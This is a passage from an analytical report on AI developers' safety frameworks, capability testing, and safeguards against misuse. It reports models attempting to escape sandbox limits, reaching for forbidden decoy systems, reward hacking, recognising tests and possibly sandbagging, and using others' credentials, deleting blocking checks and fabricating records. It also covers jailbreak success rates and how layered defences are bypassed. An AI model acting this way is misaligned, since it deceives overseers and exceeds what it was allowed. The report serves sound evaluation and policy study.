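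Stelling and colleagues placed Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but two other ratings put Google DeepMind ahead. The monitoring project AI Lab Watch gave it 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also rates it above Meta. Besides written promises, these two ratings cover things such as safety research and published test results. Meta scored better on the frameworks alone because it described threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail, while Google relied more on phrases that left it free to decide later.

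### Discretion and uncertain science

There is a good argument for leaving companies some discretion. Anthropic's first policy required safety tests every three months. After once finishing three days late, the company concluded that this interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones and extended it to six months. It also dropped some detailed testing rules because new research can make such methods outdated. A company that promised to run a particular test could keep its promise even after the test stopped revealing anything useful.

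But the longer interval also gave models more time to improve between tests. Flexible methods are therefore easier to defend when the developer tests early and leaves a wide safety margin.

Scientific uncertainty also does not justify every kind of discretion. A company may be unable to name the best test for biological risk two years in advance, but it can still have an internal auditor and explain why it weakened a promise. Stelling and colleagues accept that outside audits could partly replace firm public promises, because an auditor can check what a company does even if its framework is vague. Without such audits, outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

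### OpenAI reaches its highest level

OpenAI first treated a new model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and described the rating as a precaution in the model's system card. Seven months later it had its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that, when suitably equipped, can find new vulnerabilities and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction.

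On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later.

At the Critical level, OpenAI needed safeguards during development as well as before release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company isolated its test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of Astra's weights and added monitoring. It also paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. The new monitoring took about 20% extra computing power.

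OpenAI then tested whether Astra would try to reach forbidden systems when it struggled with a task. National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra stayed within its task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried to access decoy targets in 56% of comparable tests. In tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

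The framework seems to have made a difference, since OpenAI accepted delays and considerable costs. But it did not define "sufficiently minimized", so outsiders cannot tell whether a 91.5% refusal rate met the requirement. If each prohibited request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 of them would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI has other safeguards besides refusals, so this is not the chance of a successful attack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the 2025 revision because OpenAI set no required level of assurance for its safeguards.

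The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence against the framework. OpenAI had not rated the unreleased model involved as Critical. Its chief scientist admitted that the company was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. A capability threshold cannot trigger the right safeguards if the developer misjudges the capability. The breach also suggests that some safeguards during development should start well below Critical.

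OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited its models. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes some new practices, including safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before outside release. It also reports that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But it says the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is weak wording for such an important check.

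### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. This commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

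Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It also doubts that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND describes its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

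Another reason is that the thresholds were much less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution but found that such uncertain results were a poor basis for persuading other companies or governments to act.

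Williams and Freund add that the old pledge gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company into expensive safeguards or a pause. They also point out that the pledge was never absolute. The 2023 policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

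Anthropic's previous policy promised strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not keep up. The new policy promises more modest safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen under certain conditions. It will delay development or deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also match its competitors' safety standards if there is strong evidence that all developers of such models have catastrophic risk under control. In a close race, neither condition is likely to hold for long. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances, and it delayed training in November 2026.

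Critics object most to Anthropic breaking its promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. They also worry that the company is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

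The timing gives critics another reason for suspicion. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out that it had was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6, but the new policy removed a requirement that the company might soon have had to meet.

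Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a promise to produce a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the reports, it must cover certain models that it uses only internally and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the argument depends heavily on the risks that competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some board members, must approve the report. This requirement is a useful check on the "boiling frog" problem, in which each developer treats its own contribution as negligible. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a pledge that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

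Their argument is persuasive on honesty but weaker on safety. A company that openly reports an unacceptable risk can still go ahead, and any competitor can use the same argument about falling behind. Outside review is therefore important, but Anthropic must arrange it only if the trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the research threshold and the public report omits important information.

The early record of the roadmap is mixed. Anthropic had met two goals by April 2026, but these only required it to launch some security research projects and complete an internal report. A more demanding goal was to find ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system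 with bug bounties run between April and September. This is progress on a hard problem, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

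## Testing for dangerous capabilities and what the tests miss

A capability threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Developers and government institutes try to detect this with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when testers give it every chance to succeed.

People easily confuse capability evaluations with three other methods. Tests of behaviour examine what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it ignores a warning to finish a job. Human uplift studies, like the biology trial, measure how much better people do a task with a model than without one. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for any way to make a model or its safeguards fail, usually without a fixed list of tasks. A result from one method cannot replace results from the others, because a model may be able to break into a network and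 never try, or have extensive biology knowledge and still be little help to a beginner. The Hugging Face breach required both the skill to break in and a tendency to use that skill without instructions.

### A simulated break-in, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model can attempt a whole attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

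Testers start with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. In Zero Energy, the attacker wants to take over the research systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial work. The AI model has to carry out the attack alone.

Testers then turn the threat into a task. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate sections for the corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that watches for attacks on each machine, and a dedicated computer for administrators. The model starts on a machine with hacking tools and a network connection but no passwords. AISI tells it to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section, but not how to do so.

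AISI also planted no weaknesses for the model to find, unlike in its earlier ranges. One earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and that a newer version completed it in six. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

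Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. AISI switched off the safeguards that would make the models refuse to hack, and it let them work for many hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI still thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results.

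Each run was scored only on whether it recovered the password. The table combines figures from Help Net Security and Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

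An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The last step is to compare the result with a threshold. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity either by exploiting unknown flaws in many real critical systems or by carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Zero Energy is good evidence on new kinds of attack, since the models had only a goal and invented techniques as they went, but it is much weaker evidence on real critical systems, since it simulates one office network.

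OpenAI had already rated both Astra models as Critical, so AISI's finding supported the rating but did not trigger it. AISI published its result in December, three months after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Detailed outside tests can easily come too late to inform the decision they are meant for.

### What the range leaves out

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system that could notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

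The models also had an unplanned advantage. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The successes are therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a network once they have a way in, but weak evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version of the simulation.

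Other omissions may have made the range harder than a real network. It had no staff for an attacker to trick and no forgotten old software. Most organisations also rely on cloud services, which could help or hinder an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC thinks the newest models could, perhaps even probably, break into some British company networks on their own, but it does not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, though nobody can yet say what share of networks the models could break into.

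### What a success or failure can show

If a model succeeds on a fair test, it has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have run out of time, had poor tools or deliberately underperformed. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI says it might with more time, more computing power or a different setup. Even after a long series of failures, there is some chance that the next attempt will succeed.

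Test results are therefore best read as the minimum a model can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI thinks the two Astra models can probably do more than its results show. A developer who wants to release a model needs evidence of an upper limit on what it can do, which no capability test can supply alone. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes applied safeguards as a precaution.

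A success can also mislead if the model remembered the answer from its training data or found a shortcut that would not exist outside the test.

### Tests become too easy

A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, saturated in 14 months. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had since corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot account for much of the rise.

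METR considers task-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable, partly because only five of its 228 tasks would take a skilled person at least that long. One extra success or failure on those five changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

Harder tests take time to build. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt. If the task horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 2.4-fold in five months (2^(5/4)). AISI now worries that models could outgrow new ranges before they are finished.

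Testers can delay saturation by including tasks that are far too hard for current models. The security company Irregular does this with FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
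| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite tasks leave room to measure later models. But GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy tasks than on Hard ones. Either there are too few tasks for stable percentages, or the grades do not match how hard the tasks are for AI models. In both cases, a model might solve an Elite task before it masters the Hard ones.

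### Scores depend on the scoring rules

In June 2026, METR reported three different task horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs, and warned that the figures were not robust.

The choice of scoring rule matters a great deal when models cheat. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times. It solves the task honestly 40 times, passes 20 times by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and fails 40 times. Its success rate is 60% if the tester counts every pass, 40% if the tester counts the exploits as failures, and 50% if the tester discards them and divides 40 by the remaining 80. Each rule is defensible, but counting exploits as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly on those attempts. Counting them as successes may credit the model with a skill it lacks, although in a hacking test, finding such a flaw is itself worrying.

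Cheating of this kind, known as reward hacking, varies widely between models. Across 25 scenarios, the testing company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. How those two models compare could change greatly depending on the scoring rule.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on the scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests and about 30% on a different benchmark, which *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes as still in progress. Human reviewers can make mistakes as well. When automatic graders marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's answers as cheating, peralice first suspected the graders were faulty, because the model's explanations seemed honest. A closer look showed that the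 explanations did not match the code.

### Results do not carry over to real use

The evaluation gap is the failure of pre-release tests to predict how a model behaves in real use. OpenAI found such a gap in 2026 with an internal model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, the company said that limited internal use had revealed unwanted behaviour that its tests had not captured. OpenAI had trained the model to work for very long periods without giving up, and the model also kept trying to get around the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran. A short test would probably miss such behaviour because the model would have little occasion to persist. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the behaviour it had seen, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

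Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, contrary to what one might expect. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six models respected warnings during long tasks, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

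In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, the models mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. What they thought the test was about seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test concerned warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that the testers wanted them to resist malicious instructions hidden in their material. This makes sense, since a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a trick has a reason to ignore it.

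Hsu and Arnesen also tested this explanation with an experiment. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. These results support the explanation, but the test cases match the real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

A test that makes models look worse than they are can still mislead developers, because the gap between test results and real use varied enough that it could reverse a comparison. Suppose one model scores 50% in the test and does 10 points better in real use, while another scores 45% and does 37 points better. Their real success rates are 60% and 82%, so a developer who looked only at the test would choose the less safe model.

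### Models recognise tests

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to reduce "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained the OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

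The models also often recognised that they were being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers found a causal link between this recognition and lower rates of covert action. Some of the roughly thirtyfold drop may therefore disappear in real use, though how much cannot be determined from the study. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), two researchers from the same organisations, confirm in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

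Models' awareness that they are being tested has become more common and harder to detect. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. A tester who searched its output for such remarks would have missed most cases. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near US levels within a few months, according to findings from the laboratory Neo Research, reported by Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

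On 3 December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models become better at spotting tests with each generation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says this threatens the validity of its results, which could overstate or understate how often a model will misbehave in use. More capable models notice artificial data, tools that give inconsistent answers, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Models can even recognize simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools make mistakes.

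A small experiment by peralice suggests how strong the effect can be. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment that tempted it to cheat. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Hsu and Arnesen, by contrast, found that merely announcing a test had no significant effect. The results may differ because peralice's sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked like telling a model the correct objective.

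Evaluation awareness is a more direct problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability. A model that recognises Zero Energy as a simulation still has to break into it to succeed, but it could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and its scores on some biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz mentions sandbagging as a worry in this case in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A slight fall is weak evidence of sandbagging, since scores also vary for ordinary reasons, but the test alone cannot rule it out.

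### Research that could narrow the gap

The most useful step would be to routinely compare tests with real use. OpenAI has started to track the difference that Hsu and Arnesen measured. If other developers did the same and published the results, testers could learn which kinds of test predict behaviour well and drop the rest. Outsiders have few usage records of their own, so much of this work depends on the companies. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining how well its evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

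Researchers need better ways to interpret failure on capability tests. They could repeat a test with increasing amounts of time and computing power and see whether the success rate is still rising at the largest budget. If it is, the test has not reached the model's limit. Cyber ranges also need active defenders, since Zero Energy provides no evidence on whether the models could escape a competent security team.

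An open-ended search can find failures that a fixed set of tasks would miss because nobody thought of them. OpenAI also uses AI agents with large computing budgets to search its models for weaknesses. According to Infobae, these audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. If a search finds nothing, it is hard for the developer to tell whether the model has no such weaknesses or the search missed them.

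### Why imperfect tests are still worth running

Tests can improve a decision even if they don't settle how dangerous a model is. OpenAI tightened its protections for GPT-6 Astra based on preliminary results, before it had confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI also says that fixed tests remain useful for comparing models and spotting when a new one has become worse. Before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, tests showed that the model had become less resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Such comparisons need care, especially for behaviour, because rankings may reverse, but a sharp drop on an unchanged test still deserves investigation.

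The main danger of testing for dangerous capabilities is false reassurance. A developer who removes safeguards because of a low score may be worse off than one who never ran the test. It is safer to add safeguards as soon as a model scores high, and to relax existing ones only when other evidence, such as records of real use, supports a low score.

Tests of the most capable models also give everyone else some warning. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, and the NCSC expects open models with hacking skills like Astra's during 2027. The NCSC has advised organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment made in 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix known flaws within hours instead of days. Defenders can act on that advice before criminals have a comparable open model, which no developer can switch off.

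## Safeguards against misuse, in hosted and in open-weight models

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model usually still wants to sell the model, so it tries to keep that capability from people who would misuse it. This is much easier with a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls and which customers use over the internet, than with an open-weight model, which anyone can copy. Ziosi and colleagues sort the available measures by whether they apply to the training data, the model, the system around it or the wider world. The developer of a hosted model can combine all four kinds.

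### The layers around a hosted model

The first safeguard developers can apply is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A model that has never processed virology papers should be less able to help anyone make a virus, whatever they ask. But the data sets are far too large for people to read, so developers rely on automated filters. Bengio and colleagues note that these filters are expensive and make mistakes, partly because the text is in many languages and the same passage can be harmful in one context and useful in another. Removing the material also leaves legitimate biologists with a less knowledgeable model.

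Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests. People rate its answers, and the training favours the kind they prefer. In adversarial training, developers also attack the model themselves and train it to handle those attacks. Refusals need little extra computing power once the model is in use, but developers can only train against attacks they know about. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

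Classifiers are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage version from Anthropic. The first stage checks the model's internal activity in every exchange, using very little computing power, and the second is a small language model trained for the purpose. Testers found no "universal jailbreak" (a method that works across many prohibited requests) that got the model to answer all eight test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The extra computing power was 3.5% on a scale relative to the previous generation of classifiers, not 3.5% of the computing power needed to run the model.

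The system refused 0.05% of real customers' requests, or one in 2,000. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, the system refuses 50 requests for every 100,000 it receives, and at most one of those refusals is justified. Almost all the refused requests are harmless, but they are so few that refusing them seems well worth it for protection against biological weapons. The tradeoff is worse for hacking, because ordinary security work looks much more like an attack.

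Developers can monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests, which a check of one exchange would miss. If they find such a pattern, they can ban the customer. Monitoring reduces privacy, since the developer has to store and analyse the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Bengio and colleagues add that bans can hinder useful safety research, presumably because someone testing a safeguard behaves much like someone attacking it.

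A developer can also check who its customers are and give only some of them access to sensitive functions. Anthropic took this approach in April 2026 with its Mythos model, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* describes Project Glasswing, in which companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase worked to repair flaws that Mythos had found in important software. Verified access can reduce wrongful refusals, because the developer can relax the filters for people it trusts. But users give up their anonymity, and a small charity or a researcher abroad may find it much harder than a large bank to get approval. Verified access also offers little protection if a criminal steals an approved customer's login.

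These safeguards are useless if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft by December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Some security improvements could come quickly, but securing the buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years. Companies also lack the secret intelligence about attackers that governments have. A stolen model could be more dangerous than one its developer chose to publish, because the developer might have relied on filters outside the model and done nothing to make the model itself safe to release, and defenders might not know that criminals had it.

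### How well the safeguards hold

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of more than 30 advanced systems up to October 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested, but the effort required rose sharply in some cases. An expert needed about ten minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one leading model, and more than seven hours to get past those of another released six months later. AISI expects a beginner would need far longer.

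Seven hours would not deter a determined expert, but this is still a big improvement. It makes attacks take more effort, excludes many less skilled people, and gives the developer more time to notice an attack. However, the comparison covers only two models and one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found that safeguards outside biology were often much weaker, and that some recent models had weak safeguards even in biology.

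More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. When AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, the science scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. A careless company could therefore do much better with existing methods, but there is no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models become more intelligent.

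### The arithmetic of defence in depth

Every safeguard fails sometimes, so developers combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. OpenAI says that if one of its safeguards fails, others can prevent the harm, limit the consequences or alert its staff.

Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, the share of attempts that gets through all three is

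0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that an attempt that passes the first layer has a 50% chance of passing each later one. The share becomes

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

Out of 10,000 attempts, 250 succeed instead of ten. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because an attempt that fools the first layer is often carefully designed, and two classifiers trained on the same examples tend to miss the same things. With this much overlap, a developer would need eight layers to get the success rate below 0.1%.

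Adding a different kind of safeguard therefore makes more sense than adding another copy of the same kind. Account monitoring, for example, can limit how many attempts an attacker makes. If each attempt has an independent 2.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans the attacker after ten attempts, the chance falls to 22%. Identity checks make it harder for a banned attacker to return with a new account. Both figures understate the risk if one success reveals a method that the attacker can reuse, so developers also have to repair weaknesses quickly.

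Extra layers also block more harmless requests. If three classifiers each refuse a different 0.05% of harmless requests, customers face three times as many wrongful refusals as with one. That may be acceptable for preventing biological weapons but not for preventing ordinary fraud, where each successful attempt does much less damage.

### What remains after publication

Most of these layers work only because the developer controls the computers that run the model. The table shows what happens to the layers when the developer publishes the model's weights.

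| Layer | After publication |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Still has an effect, but others can train the model on the missing material |
| Training to refuse | Users can cheaply undo it |
| Classifiers | Users can leave them out |
| Account monitoring | The developer no longer sees the requests and has no accounts to ban |
| Verified identity | Anyone can download the model |
| Security of the weights | The weights are no longer secret |

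Criminals can download open-weight models with the safeguards already removed. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reported in September 2025 that Hugging Face already hosted thousands of such versions of advanced models. Some models are released with little protection. When the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it helped with hacking tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

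Deleting a dangerous model from a repository would put off many casual users, but it would not remove the copies people have already made. The developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in British AI policy.

The difference between hosted and open-weight models is not absolute. OpenAI and Anthropic told the same committee that they could stop or withdraw a dangerous model. But according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI's representative added that the company does not always control a model that someone else hosts. Some developers also let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, which AISI warns can create weaknesses that are hard to repair.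 Even so, a company can normally be told to switch off a model it hosts, while nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model.

### Filtered data and tamper-resistant training

Researchers are trying to build protection into the weights. Filtering the training data is the most promising method so far. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which removing harmful examples prevented malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. The result is plausible because it should be harder to teach a model a subject it has never learned than to restore knowledge that later training has merely suppressed.

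The tenfold improvement is relative to other defences that were weak, so it does not show that filtering would stop a well-equipped attacker. AISI regards the evidence as early and thinks it is unclear how precisely developers can target the method. A filtered model may also regain some of the knowledge without any retraining if it can search the web or if a user gives it the papers that were filtered out.

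"Unlearning" is meant to suppress dangerous knowledge in a model that already has it. Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a model safe even when someone retrains it for harmful purposes. Researchers have repeatedly found that such protections are fragile, and that unlearning can damage other abilities. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss these methods and want more investment in them. Their case for research is good, but it doesn't justify publishing a dangerous model now in the hope that the protection holds.

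A developer can test what an open-weight model could do if an attacker retrained it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them to carry out malicious tasks. According to Bengio and colleagues, these versions did not reach high capability thresholds. This is the right kind of test for an open-weight model because a developer has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, which leaves the residual risk close to the inherent risk (the risk without safeguards).

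Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI set its own standard and had no outside oversight. The company also concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Under that standard, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last until the total increase is large, which is known as the "boiling frog" problem. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

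### The adaptation buffer

Developers cannot keep a dangerous capability scarce forever, because building a model that has it gets cheaper over time. Safeguards on the best models can still delay its spread. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In AISI's slightly different definition, the buffer starts when defenders know about or expect the capability and ends when malicious people can use it in practice. By that definition, early testing lengthens the buffer by alerting defenders sooner, even if it does not delay the first dangerous open model.

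Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models in general ability by about four months. AISI's trends report, based on outside data, puts the lag at four to eight months, and Bengio and colleagues, using Epoch's figures from 2025, put it at roughly a year.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. For each open-weight model, the institute looks for an earlier closed model with similar results and counts the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

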